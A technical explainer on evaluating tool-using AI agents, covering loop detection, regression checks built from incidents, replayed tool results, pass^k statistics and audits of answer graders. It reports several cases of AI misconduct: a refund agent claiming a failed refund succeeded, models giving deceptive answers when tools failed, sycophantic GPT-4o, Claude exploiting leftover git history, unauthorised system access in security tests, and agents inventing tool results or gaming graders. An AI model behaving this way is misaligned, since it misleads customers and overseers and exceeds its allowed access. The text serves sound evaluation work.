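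Exempting status checks from loop detection entirely would let an agent check on a dead job forever, so a time limit is better. If an export normally takes up to an hour, the grader can accept repeated status checks for 90 minutes. It can also require a minimum wait between checks, since an agent that checks every second makes 3,600 calls an hour.

Retries need a limit that depends on the error. A timeout or a "too many requests" error may go away, so two or three repeats are reasonable. Repeating a call won't fix "file not found" unless something else has changed.

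That last condition also matters for software. If an agent edits a program, reruns the tests and gets the same failure message as before, Chen and colleagues' rule flags the second test run, even though it tested new code. A grader can avoid this by including the state of the environment in the signature, for example as a hash of the program's files. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly flags an action when the agent takes it for the third time in the same observed state.

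### Cycles, small variations and lack of progress

An agent can also repeat a cycle of three or more steps. A rule for two alternating calls misses these longer cycles, but looking up signatures finds cycles of any length.

*TIDE* (2026) measures how much of a run such cycles take up. A cycle is a series of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state, with no shorter cycle inside it. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. The first time round may be useful exploration, so a cycle counts as a loop only if it immediately repeats the one before it. The loop ratio is

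*LR* = (number of actions in repeated cycles) / (total number of actions)

Suppose an agent looks for a file and moves through these folders, where each arrow is one action:

main → reports → main → reports → main → reports → main → invoices → file

The first trip to the reports folder and back is a cycle but not a loop. The second and third trips repeat it, and each takes two actions. Four of the run's eight actions are in loops, so the loop ratio is 50%.

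Anyone who implements this measure should test it on an alternating sequence. The formula in *TIDE*, taken literally, also counts the overlapping trip from reports to main and back, which gives 6/8 here and can exceed 100% on longer alternations. The published pseudocode, followed line by line, gives 0 for the same example because each overlapping cycle overwrites the record of the previous one. It is safer to mark every action that belongs to a repeated cycle and count each marked action once.

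Loops with small variations are harder to detect. An agent may search for "Orvane revenue 2023", then "Orvane 2023 revenue", then "revenue of Orvane in 2023", and get nothing each time. OpenRouter warns that its detector doesn't catch loops with changing inputs. A grader that treats similar calls as identical could wrongly flag an agent that is reading a long list page by page, since those calls are also nearly identical.

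A grader can check for progress instead of comparing calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests reacting when the agent's state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. The Orvane agent only looks things up, so its environment never changes, and progress has to mean new information. The grader can count the calls since the last result that was new to the run. Three differently worded searches that all return "no results" would add to the count, while each new page of a list would reset it to zero. The limit on this count should be generous, because agents often need a few unsuccessful attempts before they find something.

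### Do looping runs fail more often?

Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without loops on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks for tool-using agents. The harness summarised older steps in every experiment.

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
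| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

Every model failed more often in looping runs than in loop-free ones. But more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs succeeded, and two thirds of Qwen3-8B's loop-free runs failed.

Hard tasks take more steps and give an agent more chances to repeat itself, so the difference doesn't show that loops cause failures. Chen and colleagues ran a better test by training each model to avoid loops, using its own loops as examples of what not to do. For Qwen3-8B, the loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rose by about 7 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Loops therefore seem to be mostly a symptom of failure in the smallest model and partly a cause of it in the larger ones, although the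 training may have changed other behaviour too.

Other kinds of repetition can be associated with failure or with success. Chen and colleagues measured several on Qwen3-8B with its full history. The odds ratio below is the odds of failure in tasks with the pattern divided by the odds in tasks without it, so a value above 1 means the pattern is more common in failed tasks.

| Pattern | Tasks that contain it | Odds ratio for failure |
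|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Arguments alternate (A-B-A) within three calls | 3.3% | 3.10 |
| Nearly the same call | 75.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, result already seen | 52.3% | 0.69 |

Near-duplicate calls were more common in solved tasks, so a grader shouldn't treat them as a fault. More surprisingly, repeated calls that returned something new (second row) were more strongly associated with failure than true loops were. Comparing results therefore helps a grader find wasted calls, but it doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting failure.

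The loop rate also depends on the harness. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when the harness kept its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older steps. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from such runs and prompted the model for its next action with and without the record of its most recent call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Loop rates are therefore comparable only between agents whose harnesses keep the same amount of history. OpenClaw ends a run if the agent repeats a call and gets the same result shortly after the harness has shortened the history.

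### How well does repetition predict failure?

Yu and colleagues tested Jev, a fast model that picks each action from a list without writing out any reasoning. It worked in three text-based environments, with at most 100 actions per task: household chores, finding objects with a map, and cooking. Their counts show how a grader would do if it failed every run in which Jev took the same action three times in the same observed state:

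| | Household | Map | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 134 | 100 | 100 |
| Failed runs | 30 | 61 | 46 |
| Runs with repetition | 44 | 64 | 51 |
| Runs with repetition that failed | 30 | 61 | 44 |
| Share of flagged runs that failed (precision) | 68% | 95% | 86% |
| Share of failed runs flagged (recall) | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Successful runs wrongly flagged | 14 of 104 (13%) | 3 of 39 (8%) | 7 of 54 (13%) |

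The precision and recall figures here overstate how well repetition predicts failure. Precision is highest in the map environment partly because most runs there failed anyway. Recall is high largely because almost every failed run reached the 100-action limit, and an agent with few possible actions can hardly take 100 of them without repeating some. A fairer test would count only repetition early in the run, such as in the first 20 steps.

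A lack of repetition is an even less reliable sign of success. Only 2 of the 175 runs without repetition failed in these environments, but a third of loop-free runs failed in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *TIDE* reaches a similar conclusion about its loop ratio. On household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a loop ratio of 0.9% but solved only 16.4% of the tasks. On a frozen-lake crossing puzzle, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a ratio of 37.7% but solved the puzzle 61% of the time.

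### Should a loop fail the run?

A grader usually shouldn't check for loops. If it can check the result, that check already shows whether the agent completed the task. Adding a rule against repetition would have failed 14 successful household runs and caught no failure that the result check had missed. Yu and colleagues also chose not to label repetition as failure, and use it only as a signal that the agent may need help.

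Lowering the score is also a poor default, because it mixes efficiency with correctness. An agent that finds the right growth rate after three useless searches could get the same score as one that makes a small mistake without any repeats. Evaluators should report loops separately, as with other wasted calls, giving the share of runs that contain a loop and the number of repeats per run. Looping runs by Qwen3-8B contained 6.5 repeats on average, so the waste can be considerable.

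A loop should fail the run only if it makes the agent exceed the task's budget or if the repeated action does harm, such as sending a customer the same message five times. When there is no reference answer, as in most live systems, a loop is a good reason for a person to review the run.

### Step limits and blocked calls

A step limit guarantees that a run ends within a fixed number of steps, but it reacts late to a loop and doesn't distinguish a stuck agent from one with a lot of work to do. Bui added the hash detector partly because existing limits were too coarse.

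Reaching a limit doesn't prove that the agent failed. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that processes genetic data in 16 steps, with at most 200 tool calls per step. Six times, the agent used up its calls even though the step's output files were already complete. A program then checked the files and changed the status from failure to success. A grader should record that the agent hit the limit but still check the result.

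A harness that detects a loop still has to get the agent out of it. When Guo and colleagues' harness detected repeated identical calls, it instructed the model to stop and write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, after which eight of the steps succeeded and four failed.

A harness can also block repeated calls. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, returning the earlier result with a warning instead of running the tool again. The model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The success rate was 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it. The model used slightly more tokens with the blocker because it had to write each call before the harness could block it.

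The blocker also makes the agent look better in a log that contains only executed calls. In such a log, the loop rate fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, although the model's behaviour had barely changed. The harness should therefore log blocked calls, and the grader should count them.

Blocking repeated actions helped more in Yu and colleagues' tests, but giving the agent a better next action helped more still. In the map environment, forcing Jev to choose a different action cut excess repeats from 5,462 to about 40 and raised the success rate from 39% to 62%. When a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over for up to two actions after each detected loop, the success rate rose to 97%, even though 282 excess repeats remained.

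### Finding unbounded loops in the code

Some loops come from the software around the model. For example, a program may keep prompting the model for a plan until it gets one it can parse, with no limit on the number of attempts. A developer can find such faults before the agent runs.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's source code for cycles that can keep calling a model or a tool, or keep adding to the conversation, and then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Popular agent frameworks offer step limits, but a limit in the wrong place doesn't help. For example, if an agent is limited to ten turns but an outer loop can restart it indefinitely, the program may never stop.

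The tool reported 74 possible faults in 6,549 projects. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries and repeated tool calls, both without a limit.

This method can't replace checking the logs. It finds code that lets an agent run forever, but the stuck Orvane search could happen even in a program with a good step limit. Whether an agent wastes its permitted steps depends on what the model does, which can only be observed in a run.

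## How does an incident become a regression check?

When an agent fails in use, its developers can fix the fault and keep a test that shows whether the failure ever comes back. Developers call this a regression check. Suppose the online shop from the earlier refund example gets a complaint. Its agent told a customer that 40 euros was on its way, but the money never arrived. The shop finds this log:

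| No. | Event | Call | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | | Refund for a broken lamp, order 5512 |
| 2 | tool call | c1 | verify_identity |
| 3 | tool result | c1 | ok: customer confirmed |
| 4 | tool call | c2 | get_order: 5512 |
| 5 | tool result | c2 | ok: lamp, 40 euros, card payment |
| 6 | tool call | c3 | issue_refund: order 5512, 40 euros |
| 7 | tool result | c3 | error: card account closed |
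| 8 | final answer | | "Your refund of 40 euros is on its way." |

### From one log to a general rule

Turning this log into a check takes six steps:

1. Save the log and the environment before either changes.
2. Find the first step where the agent went wrong.
3. State the condition it violated in terms that also apply to other runs.
4. Write the check.
5. Confirm that the check fails the incident's log and passes a corrected copy.
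6. Add varied cases, including some where the agent's behaviour is right.

To make the failure reproducible, the shop should save the log along with the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions, the versions of the model and harness, and the database as it was before the run. These files will contain personal data. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records agent runs and removes secrets before storing anything. The shop should replace a customer's name with the same placeholder wherever it appears, as it does with identifiers when it compares end states.

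Some environments are too large to copy. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article from Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes a startup whose agent repairs server clusters. The startup asked Marius Buleandra of Anthropic whether there was a shortcut for building a test environment. There was none, so it had to simulate a cluster, fill it with realistic data, recreate past incidents and make the environment resettable.

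In the refund log, the first wrong step is the agent's answer on line 8. The error on line 7 came from a closed card, which isn't the agent's fault, and the agent's calls up to that point are correct. Before settling on line 8, the developers should look at what the model received. If the harness dropped the error and passed on an empty result, the harness needs a fix and its own regression check.

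The incident violated the condition that every refund the answer reports as done must match an earlier, successful refund call for the same order and amount. A check for this condition also covers other orders, other errors, and runs in which the agent never called the payment tool.

### A narrow check, a broad check and a suitable one

A check can easily be too narrow or too broad. A check that is too narrow fails a run if the order is 5512 and the answer says that a refund is on its way. One that is too broad fails a run if any tool returned an error. A suitable check follows the condition above:

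```
function check_refund_claims(run):
    if the log is incomplete:
        return "no verdict"
    for each claim in refunds_reported_as_done(run.final_answer):
        look for a result before the final answer where
            tool   = issue_refund
            status = ok
            order  = claim.order
            amount = claim.amount
        if there is none:
            return "fail"
    return "pass"
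```

The order and amount come from the arguments as executed. If the answer doesn't name the order, the check takes it from the request. Six runs show how the three versions differ:

| Run | Right verdict | Too narrow | Too broad | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| The same log, but the answer says the refund failed | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Order 7720, same error, same false claim | fail | **pass** | fail | fail |
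| Order 7720, false claim with no refund call | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| Order 5512, first attempt fails, second succeeds, agent reports the refund | pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| Order 7720, refund succeeds, agent reports it | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Bold marks a wrong verdict. The second run is the corrected copy from step 5. It differs from the incident only in its answer, so a change in the verdict must be due to the answer.

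The function that finds reported refunds is the hardest part to write. A search for "refund" would also match "the refund did not go through". It is safer to have the agent fill in a field with "refunded", "not refunded" or "unknown", and to generate the customer's message from that field.

"Unknown" covers timeouts. The payment provider may have issued the refund despite a timeout, so the agent should look up the refund's status before it reports success or failure. The varied cases should include a timeout and a result with the status "ok" but the word "declined" in its text. The check above would accept the second case as a successful refund, so the shop may want to require a refund number as well.

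An agent that tells every customer their refund has failed would pass this check, so the suite also needs tasks where the payment works and the agent has to issue the refund and report it. Anthropic ran into the same problem with web search. Testing only questions where the model should search can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

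Software can generate some of the varied cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026) turns an explanation of a failure into new executable tasks, then runs the agent on them to see whether the error recurs. If the error doesn't recur, the explanation was probably incomplete.

### Testing the grader and testing the agent

Developers can run the new check on the stored log, or they can run the agent again and check the new log. It is easy to confuse the two:

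| | Check the stored log | Run the agent again |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | the grader | the agent |
| Result | the same every time | varies between runs |
| What a failure means | the check recognises the incident | the agent still makes the mistake |
| When to repeat it | after a change to the grader | after a change to the model, prompt, tools or harness |

The incident's log should fail forever, however well the developers repair the agent. If it starts to pass, someone has broken the check.

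New runs need a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier trials. Similarly, a refund agent that finds yesterday's test refund in the database could correctly report that the customer already has the money.

It takes less work to start from the middle of the stored log and let the agent continue. The shop could give a new model lines 1 to 7 and read only its answer. Anthropic tested newer models this way, one turn at a time, after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It cautions that the results may not show how the newer models would normally behave, because each was continuing another model's actions. It therefore also built simulations of the incidents in which a model acts from the start.

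### Replaying recorded tool results

A test shouldn't move real money, and developers can't make a real payment tool fail on demand, so they can run the agent against recorded results. When the agent calls a tool, the harness looks for a recorded call with the same tool name and arguments and returns the stored result. This way, the agent gets the same closed-card response in every run.

Replay breaks when the agent makes a call that nobody recorded. Suppose the repaired agent reads the error and asks another tool whether the shop can refund by bank transfer. The incident's log has no result for that call. The harness has three reasonable options:

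- It can stop the run and return no verdict.
- It can send the call to a live tool.
- It can use a simulated tool that keeps its own state and can respond to any valid call.

It shouldn't return the most similar recorded result, because an agent that asks about order 7720 would then get the details of order 5512.

Stopping the run when the agent departs from the recording is safe, but the agent may have departed because the fix worked. If the repaired agent always asks about a bank transfer, every run ends without a verdict, so the test can never confirm the repair. A live tool avoids this but needs a sandbox, and its data may no longer match the recording. A simulated tool takes the most work but is usually the best choice for a test that will run many times.

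*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with real tools, then runs the agent again with a fault in one of the tool responses. It reuses the recorded responses for calls that match the first run, and sends later calls to the live tools once the agent diverges. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were confident answers based on incorrect tool results.

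The software can also measure whether a fix works. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised success on timeout faults from as little as 30% to 100%. With outdated data, the agent succeeded only three or four times in ten, whichever fix Mazumder and Lia tried, probably because an outdated record produces no error to trigger a retry.

Chawla and Koul's tool can replay the model's outputs too. The developer chooses which parts of the run to replay and which to run live with new code. In one of their six incidents, a refund amount came from the order number, as if the agent had asked for 5,512 euros instead of 40. The test replays the model's request and runs the new payment code live, which should now reject the amount. If a replayed part runs more or fewer times than in the recording, the test stops with an error. The test doesn't detect a change in order if the counts stay the same.

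In all six incidents, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and harmless edits. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". The tests caught 51 of them. Another 110 did not affect the result for the recorded input, and the remaining 31 altered details such as a status label, but the tools still blocked the unsafe action. When Chawla and Koul replayed the whole run from the recording, including the tool's results, they caught none of the changes because the changed code never ran.

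The 110 undetectable changes show how little a single recording covers. Refund limits of 100 and 5,000 euros both block a refund of 5,512 euros, so this test gives the same result with either limit. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would catch in practice.

For the false refund claim, the shop needs the opposite arrangement, with a live model and recorded or simulated tools. Because the model is live, the results will vary between runs.

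### How many clean runs show that a fix worked?

If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row without any fix is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the refund agent made its false claim in 20% of runs where the payment failed. After a change to the prompt, it gets through ten runs without a mistake. That would happen 10.7% of the time even if the change had done nothing, because 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. Thirteen clean runs bring the chance down to 5.5%, and fourteen to 4.4%. Rarer failures need many more:

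| Failure rate before the fix | Clean runs needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

After fourteen clean runs, the failure rate is unlikely to still be 20%, but it may not be zero. A fix that only reduced it to 5% would produce fourteen clean runs 49% of the time.

The original 20% is also an estimate. If it comes from two failures in ten runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were 10%, fourteen runs in a row would pass 23% of the time even without a fix. It is worth running the old version enough times to measure its failure rate reliably before testing the new one.

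The calculation assumes the runs are independent, but a server that runs out of memory can make many runs fail together, and a cached answer can make many pass together.

Forcing the error in every test run greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the payment tool fails in 1 of 200 real refunds, and the agent misreports 20% of those failures. The false claim then occurs once in 1,000 refunds, so a test with ordinary refunds would need 2,995 clean runs instead of 14.

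### pass@k and pass^k

Two common measures summarise repeated runs. For a task that the agent passes with probability *q*:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* runs passes, 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* runs pass, *q*ᵏ.

At a 75% success rate, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick the one good result out of several, such as writing code that can be checked with tests. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer and has to be right every time, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

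Evaluators should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time, its average pass^3 is 56%. Cubing its average success rate of 75% would incorrectly give 42%.

Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should pass nearly 100% of the time. A capability task can move to the regression suite once the agent passes it reliably. Because regression tests nearly always pass, even a small drop in their pass rate is a sign that something has broken.

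An agent that passes each of 100 tasks 99% of the time passes all of them in only 37% of complete runs. A team that blocks a release after any failure would therefore block most releases that introduced no new faults.

Some teams rerun a failed test and accept the release if a later attempt passes, which turns the requirement into pass@k. With up to three attempts, an agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund in a fifth of the cases where the payment failed would pass 99.2% of the time. It is better to set the number of runs and the number of failures allowed in advance. For false refund claims, the limit should probably be zero, because a single confirmed failure shows that the agent still makes them.

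### What developers reported after real incidents

Several developers have described incidents and the tests they added afterwards. Some of these tests found the old behaviour in newer models, but none of the accounts below reports that a new test later stopped a faulty release.

After agents kept rereading a missing file, Bui added a loop rule to OpenDev, but the rule works during the run and isn't a regression check. If the agent repeats the call after a warning, OpenDev pauses and asks the user whether to continue, because a model can ignore a warning but can't keep going through a pause. Bui's account of the change doesn't include how many loops the rule later caught. A regression check for the same incident would give the agent a task with a missing file and test whether it stops rereading the file and moves on.

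OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it. The update had made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Before launch, offline tests and a small trial with users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

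OpenAI did build the sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so we would expect some improvement. The system card doesn't describe a launch that the test blocked.

The same document includes a test that resembles the refund incident. Earlier models had made up information when a tool was unreliable, so OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes. In the browsing version, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking still did so 11% of the time, even though it had been trained on tasks of this kind.

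Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a test needs 373 requests for a 95% chance of encountering the bug at least once. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which further hid the problem. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live systems.

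Another of the bugs sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Code can detect such characters very well, as long as the check allows for users who ask for a Thai translation.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes. One was an instruction to keep messages short, which had shown no regressions in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the agent's instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. It now plans to run a broad suite of tests for each model whenever it changes the agent's instructions.

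Another change contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, much as a developer runs a new check on an old log. When given the necessary code as context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

The simulated versions of the security incidents are the clearest example of a new test finding a problem. In one scenario, the model from the most serious incident took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. These scenarios are now a standard part of Anthropic's pre-release testing. Anthropic is unsure how well the results apply to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

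### Keeping the suite useful

Every check needs an owner, because someone has to decide whether the agent, the check or the environment caused a failure. At Anthropic, dedicated teams maintain the test infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. Storing the incident's log and a sentence about the violated condition with each check helps later maintainers decide whether the check still matters.

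A team should retire a check when its condition no longer applies. If the shop stops giving refunds, the team can delete the refund check. If the shop only renames the payment tool, the check will fail every accurate report of a refund until someone updates the tool's name in the check.

A check that hasn't failed for a year may still be useful. Before deciding whether to keep it, the team should see whether recent runs still include the situation it tests. For the refund check, that means counting runs in which the payment failed.

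An incident's check is worth keeping even after the cause has been repaired. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The deeper bug appeared only in certain configurations, so a check from the first incident would have had to cover many configurations to catch it.

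A growing suite also costs more to run. In ordinary software, developers can often pick the tests that relate to the changed code. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that developers can't tell from a change to an agent which questions it will affect. The study estimates the full score from past results and a partial run, but it doesn't directly measure how well this detects regressions, so checks for serious incidents should run every time.

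A suite built from incidents covers only failures that someone noticed and reported. Arize recommends also searching the many unread logs, using a small, cheap model to group similar runs and pick out unusual ones for people to review. This search still finds only failures that have already happened. Before its security incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a security exercise gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

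## How often are programmatic graders wrong, and how are they tested?

A programmatic grader gives the same verdict every time it reads the same log, so its mistakes repeat. If it rejects the correct answer "13.5%." because of the full stop, running the Orvane agent a hundred times won't average out the error. Evaluators need to know a grader's false rejection rate, which is the share of correct runs it fails, and its false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong runs it passes.

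### Where the errors come from

Most grader errors have one of four causes: the grader misreads the answer, the reference answer is wrong, the grading rule doesn't capture the task, or the grader crashes and the crash counts as a verdict. For example, a grader that takes the last number in "13.5% [F-25]" would read the number in brackets as the answer instead of 13.5.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a clear case in τ²-bench of a grader failing a correct run. A user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also makes all five expected calls and leaves the database in the right state. The run fails because the grader requires the answer to contain "1628", a total that includes the flights the user wanted to cancel.

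The same audit has an example of the third cause. A customer wants to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without returning anything. The run passes because the grader has no rule that requires the return and checks that the database is unchanged.

Sometimes a grader's rule contradicts the task's instructions. The instructions for one task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks in May, after which agents solved several that none had solved before. A rule can also rely on the wrong evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark where a tool reports a write that it never makes, and the grader accepts the report as proof.

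### An audit of four answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) tested four programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. Two are settings of the math-verify library, one that reads LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and one that reads only plain expressions. The third tidies both texts and compares them. The fourth is a cascade that compares the texts, then the numbers, and finally the algebra.

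Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them by rule in 43 ways. Some rewrites, such as adding a full stop or a line break, can't change the meaning, so any rejection by a checker is a false rejection and nobody has to judge it. Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker claims to handle that kind of rewrite. Other rewrites, such as adding one to a number, always change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false acceptance. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts.

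| Checker | Correct variants | Returned a verdict | Accepted | Accepted, among those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The second column shows that the inputs differ somewhat because the checkers have different stated scopes, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. Without the about 2,000 reference answers that were artificial, acceptance still ranges widely, from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the text comparison. The two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the same 31,266 variants, so a published score means little unless the evaluator also reports the checker's settings.

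Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's false rejections and 74.1% of the plain setting's. For example, the LaTeX setting accepts one half written as a fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. These shares of false rejections depend on the mix of tests, and whitespace and punctuation changes made up 50% of the variants for the LaTeX setting and 68% for the plain one. They were clearly an unusual weakness for the LaTeX setting, but not for the plain setting, which rejected 50.0% of them and 48.8% of the variants that changed the markers around a formula. In either setting, one line of code can remove a trailing full stop before the comparison.

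The cascade accepted every correct variant that it did not crash on. All its errors were crashes, and it crashed on every set and every unreduced fraction. Xin counted crashes separately because they distort both error rates. If a crash counted as a verdict of "wrong", a checker that crashed on every set would appear to correctly reject every wrong set.

The cascade also accepted wrong answers. Xin tested it with answers made by adding one to the reference. Of those it judged, the cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. Its relative tolerance is 10⁻⁴, and an off-by-one answer has a relative error of 1/*r*, where *r* is the reference, so the error is within tolerance whenever *r* is at least 10,000. The average false acceptance rate of 16.0% obscures this dependence on the size of the reference. The other three checkers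 rejected every off-by-one answer.

Real agents don't produce these variants in equal proportions, so the audit can't show how much any benchmark score is off.

### Which way do graders err?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers up to September 2026. Most of the studies concern checkers that supply the reward for training models. Rule-based answer checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers. They rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct general science answers. At least 99% of the mathematics answers they accepted were correct.

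Model judges are more likely than rule-based checkers to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a model judge had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. Some models are stricter, such as a scoring model that wrongly accepted only 2.0% of answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

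Software tests are also programmatic graders, and they tend to accept wrong solutions because they try only some inputs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real programs, an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader tends to accept wrong work or reject correct work depends more on what it compares and who built it than on whether it is code or a model.

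Graders written by language models often reject correct runs. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a grader from the task description and the environment's starting state, without seeing a reference solution. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, its graders failed 97% of runs that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. Seven other systems using the same model produced graders that accepted even fewer, between 30% and 42%. A team that generates its graders this way should test them on correct runs first.

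For agents, a grader's accuracy also depends on whether it compares text or state. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. WebArena compares the text of answers, and 21.7% of its audited failures were false rejections. WorkArena checks records and fields in a business system, and none of its 24 audited failures was a false rejection. With only 24 cases, though, the true share could be as high as 14%.

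Agents trained against a grader can learn to satisfy it without doing the task.

### The same logs under three graders

Gurram's validator and a simple word match disagreed most about Gemini-2.0-Flash, but they also disagreed about other models. These are the scores, in per cent, on the same logs:

| Model | Validator | Word match | Majority of three model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1 | 54.3 | 48.6 |
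| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5 | 60.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.1 | 68.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 52.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6 | 63.4 | 29.4 |

The validator ranks o3-mini first (on only 35 runs), but the word match ranks it second from last. The word match accepts an answer if it contains any of the first three longer words of the stored reference. One reference is "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so any answer containing the word "weather" passes.

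A bad grader can also hide the result of an experiment. In Gurram's experiment with swapped arguments, the error rate measured by the validator rose by 22.0 points over 1,085 pairs of runs. The error rate rose by only 2.5 points when measured by the majority vote of the model judges, and fell by 3.2 points when measured by the word match. The word match can't detect a temperature from the wrong city, and the judges had already failed most answers in the unaltered runs.

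Three people also graded a sample of the runs, and their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of 85. Gurram replayed the correct tool calls for those 18. The results supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and described a plausible result. In four, it had correctly refused, for example because a calendar slot was already taken.

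The annotators agreed closely with one another, but they could check the answers only against the task descriptions, so they could all have made the same mistakes. This also makes the earlier agreement scores between model judges and annotators, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, harder to interpret, because a judge with a low score may have been right where the annotators were wrong.

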